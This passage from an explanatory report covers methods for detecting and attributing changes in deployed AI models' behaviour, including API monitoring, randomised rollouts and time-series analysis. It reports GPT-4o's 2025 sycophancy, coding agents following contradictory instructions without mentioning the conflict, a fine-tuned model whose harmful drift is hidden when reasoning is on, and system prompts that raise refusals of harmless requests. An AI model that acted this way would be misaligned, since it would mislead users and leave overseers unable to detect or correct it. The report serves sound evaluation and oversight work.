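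The method also assumes that the model stays fixed. On a live service, new weights could trigger the same alarm as a new prompt. An auditor who ran the test daily on one topic at the 5% level would also get about 18 false alarms a year, so they should repeat the test after a single alarm before accusing the company of steering.

### Cheaper and more frequent checks

Some outsiders track the probabilities a model gives to possible first tokens, which some APIs return, instead of analysing whole answers. These probabilities shift slightly when almost anything in the system changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) recorded them by sending the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer models. Checking one endpoint hourly for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices.

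Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes over more than four months and could date each one closely. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. The method is sensitive to new hardware as well as to new weights or prompts, so the researchers could not identify what caused the changes.

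They had slightly more success with a later method that needs only the model's output. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for inputs on which a model was almost equally likely to begin with either of two tokens, since even a tiny change to the model can alter which one it picks. They detected lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which, unlike the measurement, showed the cause: the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

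*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) tests models from many companies with fixed, public questions that can be repeated with each release. Such tests can show whether a model has become more flattering or less honest, which the probabilities for a single token cannot. The API tests cost a median of three cents per model, and the tests of coding agents cost about two dollars per configuration.

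One test presents a choice between two reasonable options, such as cat names, and compares a neutral question with "Luna is the better choice, right?" Adding "right?" made older GPT models 4 percentage points more likely to agree and newer ones 28 points less likely. For Claude models, the effect went from +7 to −32 points. But replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised agreement above the neutral question in all 45 models, so anyone monitoring with only one of these wordings would get a misleading picture of how agreeable models had become.

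Parikh also tested coding agents on instructions that contradicted the documentation in front of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the instructions without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Google's Gemini CLI and in all six in OpenCode. If the harness made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about 18% of the time. A harness effect is plausible, since Liu and Han also saw large differences between harnesses, but confirming it would take more runs. If it holds, testing a model through its API could miss a revision to the agent that people use.

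A monitor's settings can also hide a change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on medical advice, up to three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked like those of a model trained on correct advice, but with reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. Kaplan recommends testing both ways and, when a test finds no change, reporting how large a change it could have missed.

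### Disclosures that would help outsiders

Stable snapshots would make detection more reliable. An outsider could send the same questions to a frozen version and to the live one, and if the answers from both shifted on the same day, the cause would probably be the outsider's software or the provider's hardware. Snapshots also let critics check a result, as they did with the prime numbers, but in 2023 OpenAI kept them for only a few months. An API name that the provider can point to a different model is a poor substitute. Kaplan cites a test of ChatGPT-5 in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed when the test was repeated two months later under the same API name.

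Version identifiers in every response would largely solve the problem of dating changes, especially if the weights, the instruction stack and the safety filters each had their own. A hash of the prompt would show that it had changed without disclosing its text. If only the prompt's identifier changed on the day the answers shifted, the new wording would be the leading explanation. Outsiders could also check the identifiers against hourly monitoring, because a lasting shift with no new identifier would mean that the identifiers didn't cover everything that affects the answers.

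To attribute a change in behaviour to a specific text, outsiders need archived prompts they can run. Public archives often omit tool descriptions, and *The New York Times* had to replay Grok's old prompts on whatever model xAI offered at the time. An outsider would need the full set of instructions, the model snapshot they ran on, and a way to swap one text for another. They could then compare both versions on the same inputs, including real conversations from WildChat, and remove the changed lines one at a time.

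Even with these disclosures, outsiders could not isolate the effect of a revised model spec, because they would still not have two models that differ only in the version of the spec used for training.

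## How the cases compare, and which study designs support a causal claim

Companies have the weights, prompts and logs that outsiders lack, yet rival explanations survive even in the cases they investigated themselves.

| Case | What was revised | What else changed | Comparison used | Strongest remaining rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code, 35 releases | Prompts and tool descriptions | Tool code, sampling defaults | Same model and tasks for every release | The tools' code, not their descriptions |
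| Claude Code, April 2026 | Length limit in the system prompt | Effort setting, reasoning bug, new model | Line ablation | A chance drop in one evaluation |
| Grok, July 2025 | Deprecated instructions added by accident | Public prompt, hostile users | Line ablation | The public "politically incorrect" line |
| ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality | Personality prompt, used in training | Models, menus, other rewards | Rates with and without the prompt; withdrawal | Another reward for whimsical language |
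| OpenAI's Model Spec | Several editions | Models and training methods | Six models on one test suite | Better training, whatever the wording |
| Deployment simulation | The model, usually not a text | Traffic, prompt updates | Same conversations, new model | Differences between simulation and product |
| Meta, January 2025 | Hate-speech policy | Enforcement, reviewer training | Published rates before and after | Weaker enforcement |
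| Anthropic's safety filters | Constitution | Base model, thresholds, training data | Fixed attacks and red-teaming | The other design changes |
| Election study by Cen and colleagues | Unknown to outsiders | The researchers' own set-up | Same questions almost daily | A change in that set-up |

The ablations of Claude Code and Grok come closest to isolating the effect of a text, because engineers could run the same model with and without particular lines. But they measured effects on test inputs, and a 3% drop on one evaluation doesn't show how many of the April complaints the length limit caused. Meta's figures, by contrast, describe what people saw on the live platform, but they combine the effects of the new rules and the weaker enforcement.

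A company could avoid both problems by randomly assigning live users to the old or new text during the same weeks. None of the companies in the table has published such a comparison for its revision.

### Randomising a text while the model stays fixed

In a randomised rollout, or A/B test, software randomly assigns each user to one version of the text and keeps them on it. Both groups use the same weights, tools and filters and are exposed to the same news, so any difference between their averages beyond chance comes from the text. Unlike a replay, the test also captures how people respond, including what they type next and whether they come back.

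Two studies of a career-reflection chatbot in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) show why random assignment matters. The researchers rewrote the system prompt between the studies because the first participants had found the chatbot repetitive. The model and the activities stayed the same, but the participants were new. The researchers therefore treat comparisons of the chatbot's behaviour as descriptive, since any change could come from the prompt, the people or both.

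In *Persuasive or Neutral?*, Jirpongopas, Lutz and colleagues (2025) randomised the prompt of an assistant on a travel-planning site. The assistant used GPT-4o and the same base prompt for all 282 users who chatted with it. For one group, the prompt also included instructions to use an enthusiastic tone, the persona of a charming hotel concierge, and emojis where appropriate. For another, it included an instruction to use a neutral, expressionless tone. For the rest, it included no instruction about tone.

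| Tone instruction | Users | Bought a subscription | Clicked an affiliate link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 86 | 13 (15.1%) | 17 (19.8%) |
| Neutral | 105 | 15 (14.3%) | 21 (20.0%) |
| None | 91 | 5 (5.5%) | 18 (19.8%) |

The enthusiastic prompt beat no instruction by 9.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 18.5, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Oddly, opposite instructions produced almost the same result. Both comparisons with no instruction depend on the same five subscribers in the last row. If that group had contained ten, its rate would have been 11% and neither difference would have been significant. A larger repeat would show whether tone instructions increase subscriptions or the third group's rate was low by chance.

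The unit of assignment is whatever the software randomises, such as a message, a user or a whole community. These 282 users wrote 1,301 messages, and one of them wrote 136. Treating the messages as independent would exaggerate the evidence, because messages from one person tend to be alike. A standard correction divides the number of messages by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the average number of messages per user and *ρ* is the correlation between messages from the same user. With *m* = 4.6 and a correlation of 0.3, the 1,301 messages are worth about 625 independent ones, and fewer still when one person writes a tenth of them. Jirpongopas and colleagues allowed for this when they found that users wrote about 11 more words per message under the enthusiastic prompt.

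The user is usually the smallest unit that a study can safely randomise. Randomising each message separately would give more units, but users would then encounter both versions of the specification within one conversation, and the effects of one would carry over to the other.

Researchers can randomise within a person when each participant does several separate tasks. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), each participant made ten decisions in random order, some alone and some after talking to a chatbot. In some conversations the chatbot had an ordinary system prompt, and in others the prompt also told it to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Comparing each participant with themselves removes differences between people. The researchers also randomly assigned GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, so they could check whether the extra wording affected both models equally. Carryover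 remains a risk, because someone flattered in one task may trust the chatbot more in the next.

### Users who affect one another

Random assignment gives misleading results if the text one person receives affects someone else. Grok replies in public threads, so users assigned to the old prompt would still read replies written under the new one.

Online communities face the same problem when they test written rules. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) studied a Reddit feature that checks a draft post against a community's rules, warns its author and can block the post until it complies. They randomly assigned 97,616 users in 33 communities to have the feature or not, and followed each for 28 days. Posts written with the feature received 28.6% more comments. But readers have limited time, so some of those comments might otherwise have gone to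 the other group's posts. If so, giving everyone the feature would raise the total by less than 28.6%.

The groups also shared moderators. If the feature reduced the number of bad posts, moderators may have had more time to find and remove posts by users who didn't have it. The difference in removals would then overstate the feature's benefit.

Assigning whole discussions or communities reduces this interference. Matias's *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* describes an experiment in Reddit's science community in which randomly chosen discussions displayed the rules at the top. Across 2,190 discussions, displaying the rules increased newcomers' comments by 70%. Some interference is still possible because a person who reads the rules in one discussion may remember them in another.

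*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* describes an experiment that randomly assigned participants to six parallel communities created on Reddit: two with civility norms, two that paid people to take part, and two controls. This design keeps the groups largely apart but leaves very few units. A comparison of the norm communities with the controls involves four communities, and there are only six ways to choose which two receive the norms. If the communities are the units of analysis, even the most extreme result in the expected direction would therefore occur by chance one time in six.

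### Novelty and the choice of outcome

People sometimes react to a change because it is new. Suppose a friendlier prompt raises satisfaction by three points in its first week and by half a point in its eighth. A one-week test would overstate the lasting benefit sixfold. To detect this, a company can keep some users on the old prompt for several months and compare the two groups each week. It can also look separately at people who joined after the test began, since neither prompt is a change for them.

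The result can also depend on what the researchers count. In Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, users with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts, but the number of posts still up after 72 hours rose by 5.8%. A company that cared only about posting activity would therefore have dropped a feature that increased the number of acceptable posts.

Counts can also mislead, as Meta's falling number of enforcement mistakes did. If posting rules leads to many more comments, moderators may remove more comments even though a smaller share break the rules.

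Refusal counts often mislead in studies of chatbots. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested 72 system prompts and a condition with no system prompt. The prompts changed how readily models refused requests in general more than how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones. A test that counted only refusals of harmful requests could therefore show a safety gain but miss a rise in refusals of harmless ones.

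A result for one text and outcome may not carry over to others. Unlike the science-community experiment, *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) found no significant effect of any of seven messages on engagement with harmful content. Its 4,081 participants saw messages about norms, empathy or reputation on entering a simulated newsfeed. The two experiments differed in wording, setting and outcome, so their results are compatible, but it would be unwise to assume that a civility message will improve behaviour.

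### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's A/B test results for an update to GPT-4o looked good before the update's release in April 2025. Within days of the release, users complained that ChatGPT had become sycophantic. It flattered them and, more seriously, encouraged doubts, anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a bundle of training changes that included better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but in the company's early assessment, they may together have made the model more sycophantic, partly because a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the model's behaviour moved away from a written rule.

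OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports training a copy of the model without the new reward, so how much each change contributed is a matter of judgement.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users in the A/B tests preferred the new version and were more likely to return daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update. The A/B tests may well have measured users' preferences correctly, but those preferences were a poor guide to whether the model was flattering people. OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings as one measure in such tests, which gave an advantage to an update trained to earn them.

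Even with a direct measure of sycophancy, OpenAI would have missed part of the problem if it had compared the update only with the March version that the update replaced. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which would include the March version that OpenAI went on to restore.

Detecting rare harms would have required a much larger test. After releasing GPT-5 in August, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. To detect an update that doubled such a rate with the usual 80% power, a test would need about 34,000 users on each version.

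OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the March model on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

| Period | Model | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | March version | Probably the old prompt |
| 25 to 27 April | April version | Old prompt |
| Late 27 April until the rollback on 28 April | April version | Patched prompt |
| After the rollback | March version | Patched prompt |

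This timeline cannot show the patch's effect, even though all four combinations of model and prompt may have been live at some point. The patched prompt ran with the April model for less than a day before the rollback began, and then an increasing share of users had the March model. By that weekend, people were also testing ChatGPT with deliberately bad ideas, such as a "soggy cereal cafe", which changed the mix of conversations. OpenAI could isolate the patch's effect by replaying one set of conversations through the April model with each prompt and grading the replies for sycophancy.

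Outsiders first blamed a line in GPT-4o's system prompt. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted and compared the prompts from before and after the rollback. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) highlighted an instruction to "match the user's vibe", which the new prompt replaced with advice to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee had encouraged this explanation by writing that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects".

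Willison later added a correction saying OpenAI had confirmed that the "vibe" line wasn't the cause. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. It therefore couldn't explain the new behaviour by itself, though it might have interacted with the new weights. Comparing the two prompts could only show which words OpenAI had changed in response to the problem.

### Interrupted time series

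When a company has already given everyone the new text, an analyst can use the past to estimate what would have happened without it. An interrupted time series fits a line to the measurements before the revision and tests whether the level or the slope changed afterwards:

*Y*(*t*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*t* + *β*₂*D*(*t*) + *β*₃(*t* − *T*)*D*(*t*) + *ε*(*t*)

Here *Y*(*t*) is the measured rate in week *t*, *T* is the week of the revision, and *D*(*t*) is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. *β*₀ is the starting level, *β*₁ is the weekly trend before the revision, *β*₂ is the immediate jump, *β*₃ is the change in the weekly trend, and *ε*(*t*) is chance variation. The estimated effect *k* weeks after the revision is *β*₂ + *β*₃*k*.

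Suppose complaints start at 2.0% of conversations and rise by 0.02 percentage points a week. In week 20 the company revises its prompt, and complaints jump to 0.5 points above the old trend (*β*₂ = 0.5). That gap then shrinks by 0.04 points a week (*β*₃ = −0.04). By week 30 the rate is 2.7%, compared with 2.6% under the old trend, so the effect has fallen to 0.1 points.

Comparing the average for weeks 0 to 19 with the average for weeks 20 to 30 would show a rise of 0.61 points. The revision's average effect in weeks 20 to 30 was only 0.3 points, and the rest of the rise came from a trend that had begun long before the revision.

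This method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. The second assumption often fails for AI products. The equation would give the same *β*₂ whether a jump came from a new prompt, a new model released the same day or, as may have happened in Cen and colleagues' study, the researchers' own set-up.

The revision date must come from a version log, because an analyst who searches for the date with the biggest jump will often find one by chance. If a rollout takes a week, it is best to leave that week out. The analyst also needs many measurements before and after the revision, and must allow for the similarity of neighbouring weeks, because ignoring it makes the margin of error too small. A patch that lasts less than a day, like OpenAI's, provides too little data to estimate a slope.

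### Difference-in-differences and synthetic control

A comparison group can account for changes that affect several products at once. Suppose a company revises the prompt of one chatbot and does not change a similar chatbot. Graders measure the share of each chatbot's replies that contain errors.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised product | 2.0% | 2.6% | +0.6 points |
| Comparison product | 2.0% | 2.4% | +0.4 points |
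| Difference | | | +0.2 points |

The difference-in-differences estimate is

(2.6 − 2.0) − (2.4 − 2.0) = 0.2 percentage points

so most of the increase would have happened anyway. This relies on the assumption of parallel trends, which means that the revised product would also have risen by 0.4 points if the company had left its prompt alone. Nobody can observe that, but the assumption is more plausible if the two products moved together for months beforehand.

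When the products start at different levels, the estimated effect depends on whether the analyst compares changes in percentage points or proportional changes. Suppose the comparison product had instead risen from 1.0% to 1.2%. Subtracting this 0.2-point increase from the revised product's 0.6-point increase gives an effect of 0.4 points. But the comparison product's rate grew by a fifth, and the same proportional growth would have taken the revised product from 2.0% to 2.4%. It actually reached 2.6%, so the effect on this scale is again 0.2 points. The analyst should choose the scale before seeing the result.

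The estimate also combines the noise of four measurements. With each percentage based on 20,000 graded replies, the 95% interval around 0.2 runs from about −0.2 to +0.6, so the company couldn't rule out that the new prompt had no effect.

A good comparison group shares everything with the revised product except the revised text. Anthropic had something close to this in April 2026, when it confirmed that the API, which doesn't use Claude Code's system prompt, was unaffected. That pointed to a cause in the products built on the API, but it didn't separate the effect of the length limit from the effects of the other two changes. xAI made a similar argument when it said no other service using its models had misbehaved like the Grok bot on X.

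The comparison fails if the revision also affects the group meant to be unaffected. Suppose frustrated users move their hardest questions from the revised chatbot to the comparison product, and this raises the comparison product's error rate by 0.1 points. Without that shift, its error rate would have reached only 2.3%, so the estimate should have been at least 0.3 points. It should have been higher still if losing those questions also lowered the revised chatbot's error rate.

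When no single product is a good match, synthetic control uses a weighted average of several, with weights chosen to reproduce the revised product's history. For example, if two unrevised chatbots have error rates of 1.6% and 2.8%, weights of two-thirds and one-third give an average of 2.0%, the same as the revised product's rate before the revision. If their rates later rise to 1.9% and 3.4%, the weighted average becomes 2.4%, and the estimated effect is again 0.2 points.

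Matching a single measurement like this is easy and proves little. The weighted average needs to follow the product through many weeks of ups and downs before the revision, and the method assumes that it would have kept doing so without the revision.

The usual check is to repeat the calculation for each unrevised product as if it had been the revised one. If the revision did nothing and the products are otherwise comparable, the real estimate has a one in 20 chance of being the largest when there are 19 unrevised products, and a one in five chance when there are four. The method therefore suits a company with dozens of separate deployments better than an outsider comparing three or four chatbots.

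### Staggered rollouts and placebo checks

A company can also introduce a revision to one group of users at a time, using the groups that haven't received it yet as comparisons. If behaviour changes in each group when that group receives the revision, a news story on any one date is unlikely to explain the changes. Choosing the order at random makes this a randomised experiment. If managers choose the order, a causal claim assumes that the groups would have followed parallel trends without the revision, and that users don't change their behaviour before their group receives it.

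The analysis can go wrong if it uses groups that already have the revision as comparisons. Suppose a new prompt raises the error rate by 0.2 points in a group's first month and by 0.6 points from the second month onwards. Group A gets the prompt in month 1 and group B in month 2. During month 2, B's rate rises by 0.2 points and A's rises by another 0.4. Using A as the comparison gives 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, which suggests that the prompt reduced errors even though it increased them in both groups. Comparing each group only with groups that haven't yet received the revision avoids this problem.

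An analyst can test whether a method finds effects where there are none by repeating the calculation for placebo dates, which are weeks in which the company revised nothing. If 8 of 40 such weeks show a jump at least as large as the one after the real revision, a jump of that size is too common to be strong evidence that the revision had an effect. Jumps in ChatGPT's behaviour would often fail this check, since Williams and colleagues found that typical rates of misbehaviour varied more within a deployment than between deployments. The placebo weeks must be free of unrecorded revisions, which is another reason to keep a complete log.

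Another check is to measure outcomes that the revision should not affect. If an engineer adds a rule about medical advice and refusals rise equally for medicine and cookery, the likely cause is something broader, such as a new model. Violent content on Facebook rose after January 2025 even though the rewritten hate-speech rules didn't cover it, a sign that something broader may have changed there too.

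Passing these checks makes an attribution more credible but does not prove it. Neither check would detect a confound that began on the same date and affected only medical questions. With a small sample, the margin of error may also be too wide to reveal a problem.

### Acting before the cause is certain

Engineers often have good reason to act before these studies are finished. Deleting a line from a prompt is quick and easy to reverse. Suppose a suspect line does 10 units of harm a day if the suspicion is right, and deleting it loses 1 unit of benefit a day if the suspicion is wrong. Deleting it is worthwhile whenever

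*p* × 10 > (1 − *p*) × 1

where *p* is the probability that the line is harmful. That is true for any probability above about 9%. Waiting for 95% confidence would leave the line in place long after the evidence favoured removing it.

The same calculation can require much stronger evidence when the suspect line is a safety rule. If deleting the rule by mistake would do 10 units of harm a day and deleting it correctly would bring at most 1 unit of benefit, the engineer should be at least 91% sure that the rule is harmful before deleting it. Retraining a model or rewriting a policy that thousands of reviewers have learned also requires stronger evidence, because these changes are slow to reverse.

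There are other reasons to insist on stricter proof even when a fix seems to work. A prompt patch may hide a problem that remains in the weights and then reappears in another product, as the goblins did in Codex. Patches whose effects nobody has measured also accumulate, and later engineers don't know which they can safely remove. A hurried rollback can destroy the best chance to compare versions.

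When a company publishes an explanation for a change in behaviour, other developers may copy its fix, and courts or regulators may rely on its account. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths that plaintiffs blamed on ChatGPT. Whether a particular update changed the chatbot's behaviour matters far more in such lawsuits than it does to an engineer deciding whether to revert the update overnight.

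It is best to act early and keep investigating. OpenAI was right to patch the prompt on Sunday night without waiting for a controlled study, since the patch was easy to reverse and the model was encouraging people's worst impulses. But OpenAI needed better evidence before saying publicly that the old prompt had caused the sycophancy, and that claim turned out to be wrong.

### A protocol for revising a text

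A company that wants to know what its next revision does can prepare in five steps.

1. **Log versions.** Save the complete text that reaches the model, including tool descriptions, with identifiers for the weights, filters and grader. Record when each group of users received it. Paixão and colleagues also recommend preserving the reason for each revision.

2. **Change one thing.** Keep the model, tools and settings fixed while introducing the new text. If a prompt and a model have to launch together, run all four combinations of old and new on stored conversations first.

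3. **Fix the outcome in advance.** Write down the main measure, the expected direction, the smallest change that matters and the date of the analysis. Add a measure of possible harm, such as sycophancy, and an outcome that the revision shouldn't affect. Satisfaction scores alone would have approved the April 2025 update.

4. **Keep a holdout.** Leave a random 5% of users on the old text for two months, or long enough for novelty to fade. If that would expose them to serious harm, move everyone and replay stored conversations through both versions instead.

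5. **Report uncertainty.** Publish the estimate with its interval, the number of outcomes and revisions tested, and the rival explanations that remain. "Errors rose by 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to +0.6" tells readers that the new text may have done nothing, which "errors rose after the revision" does not.
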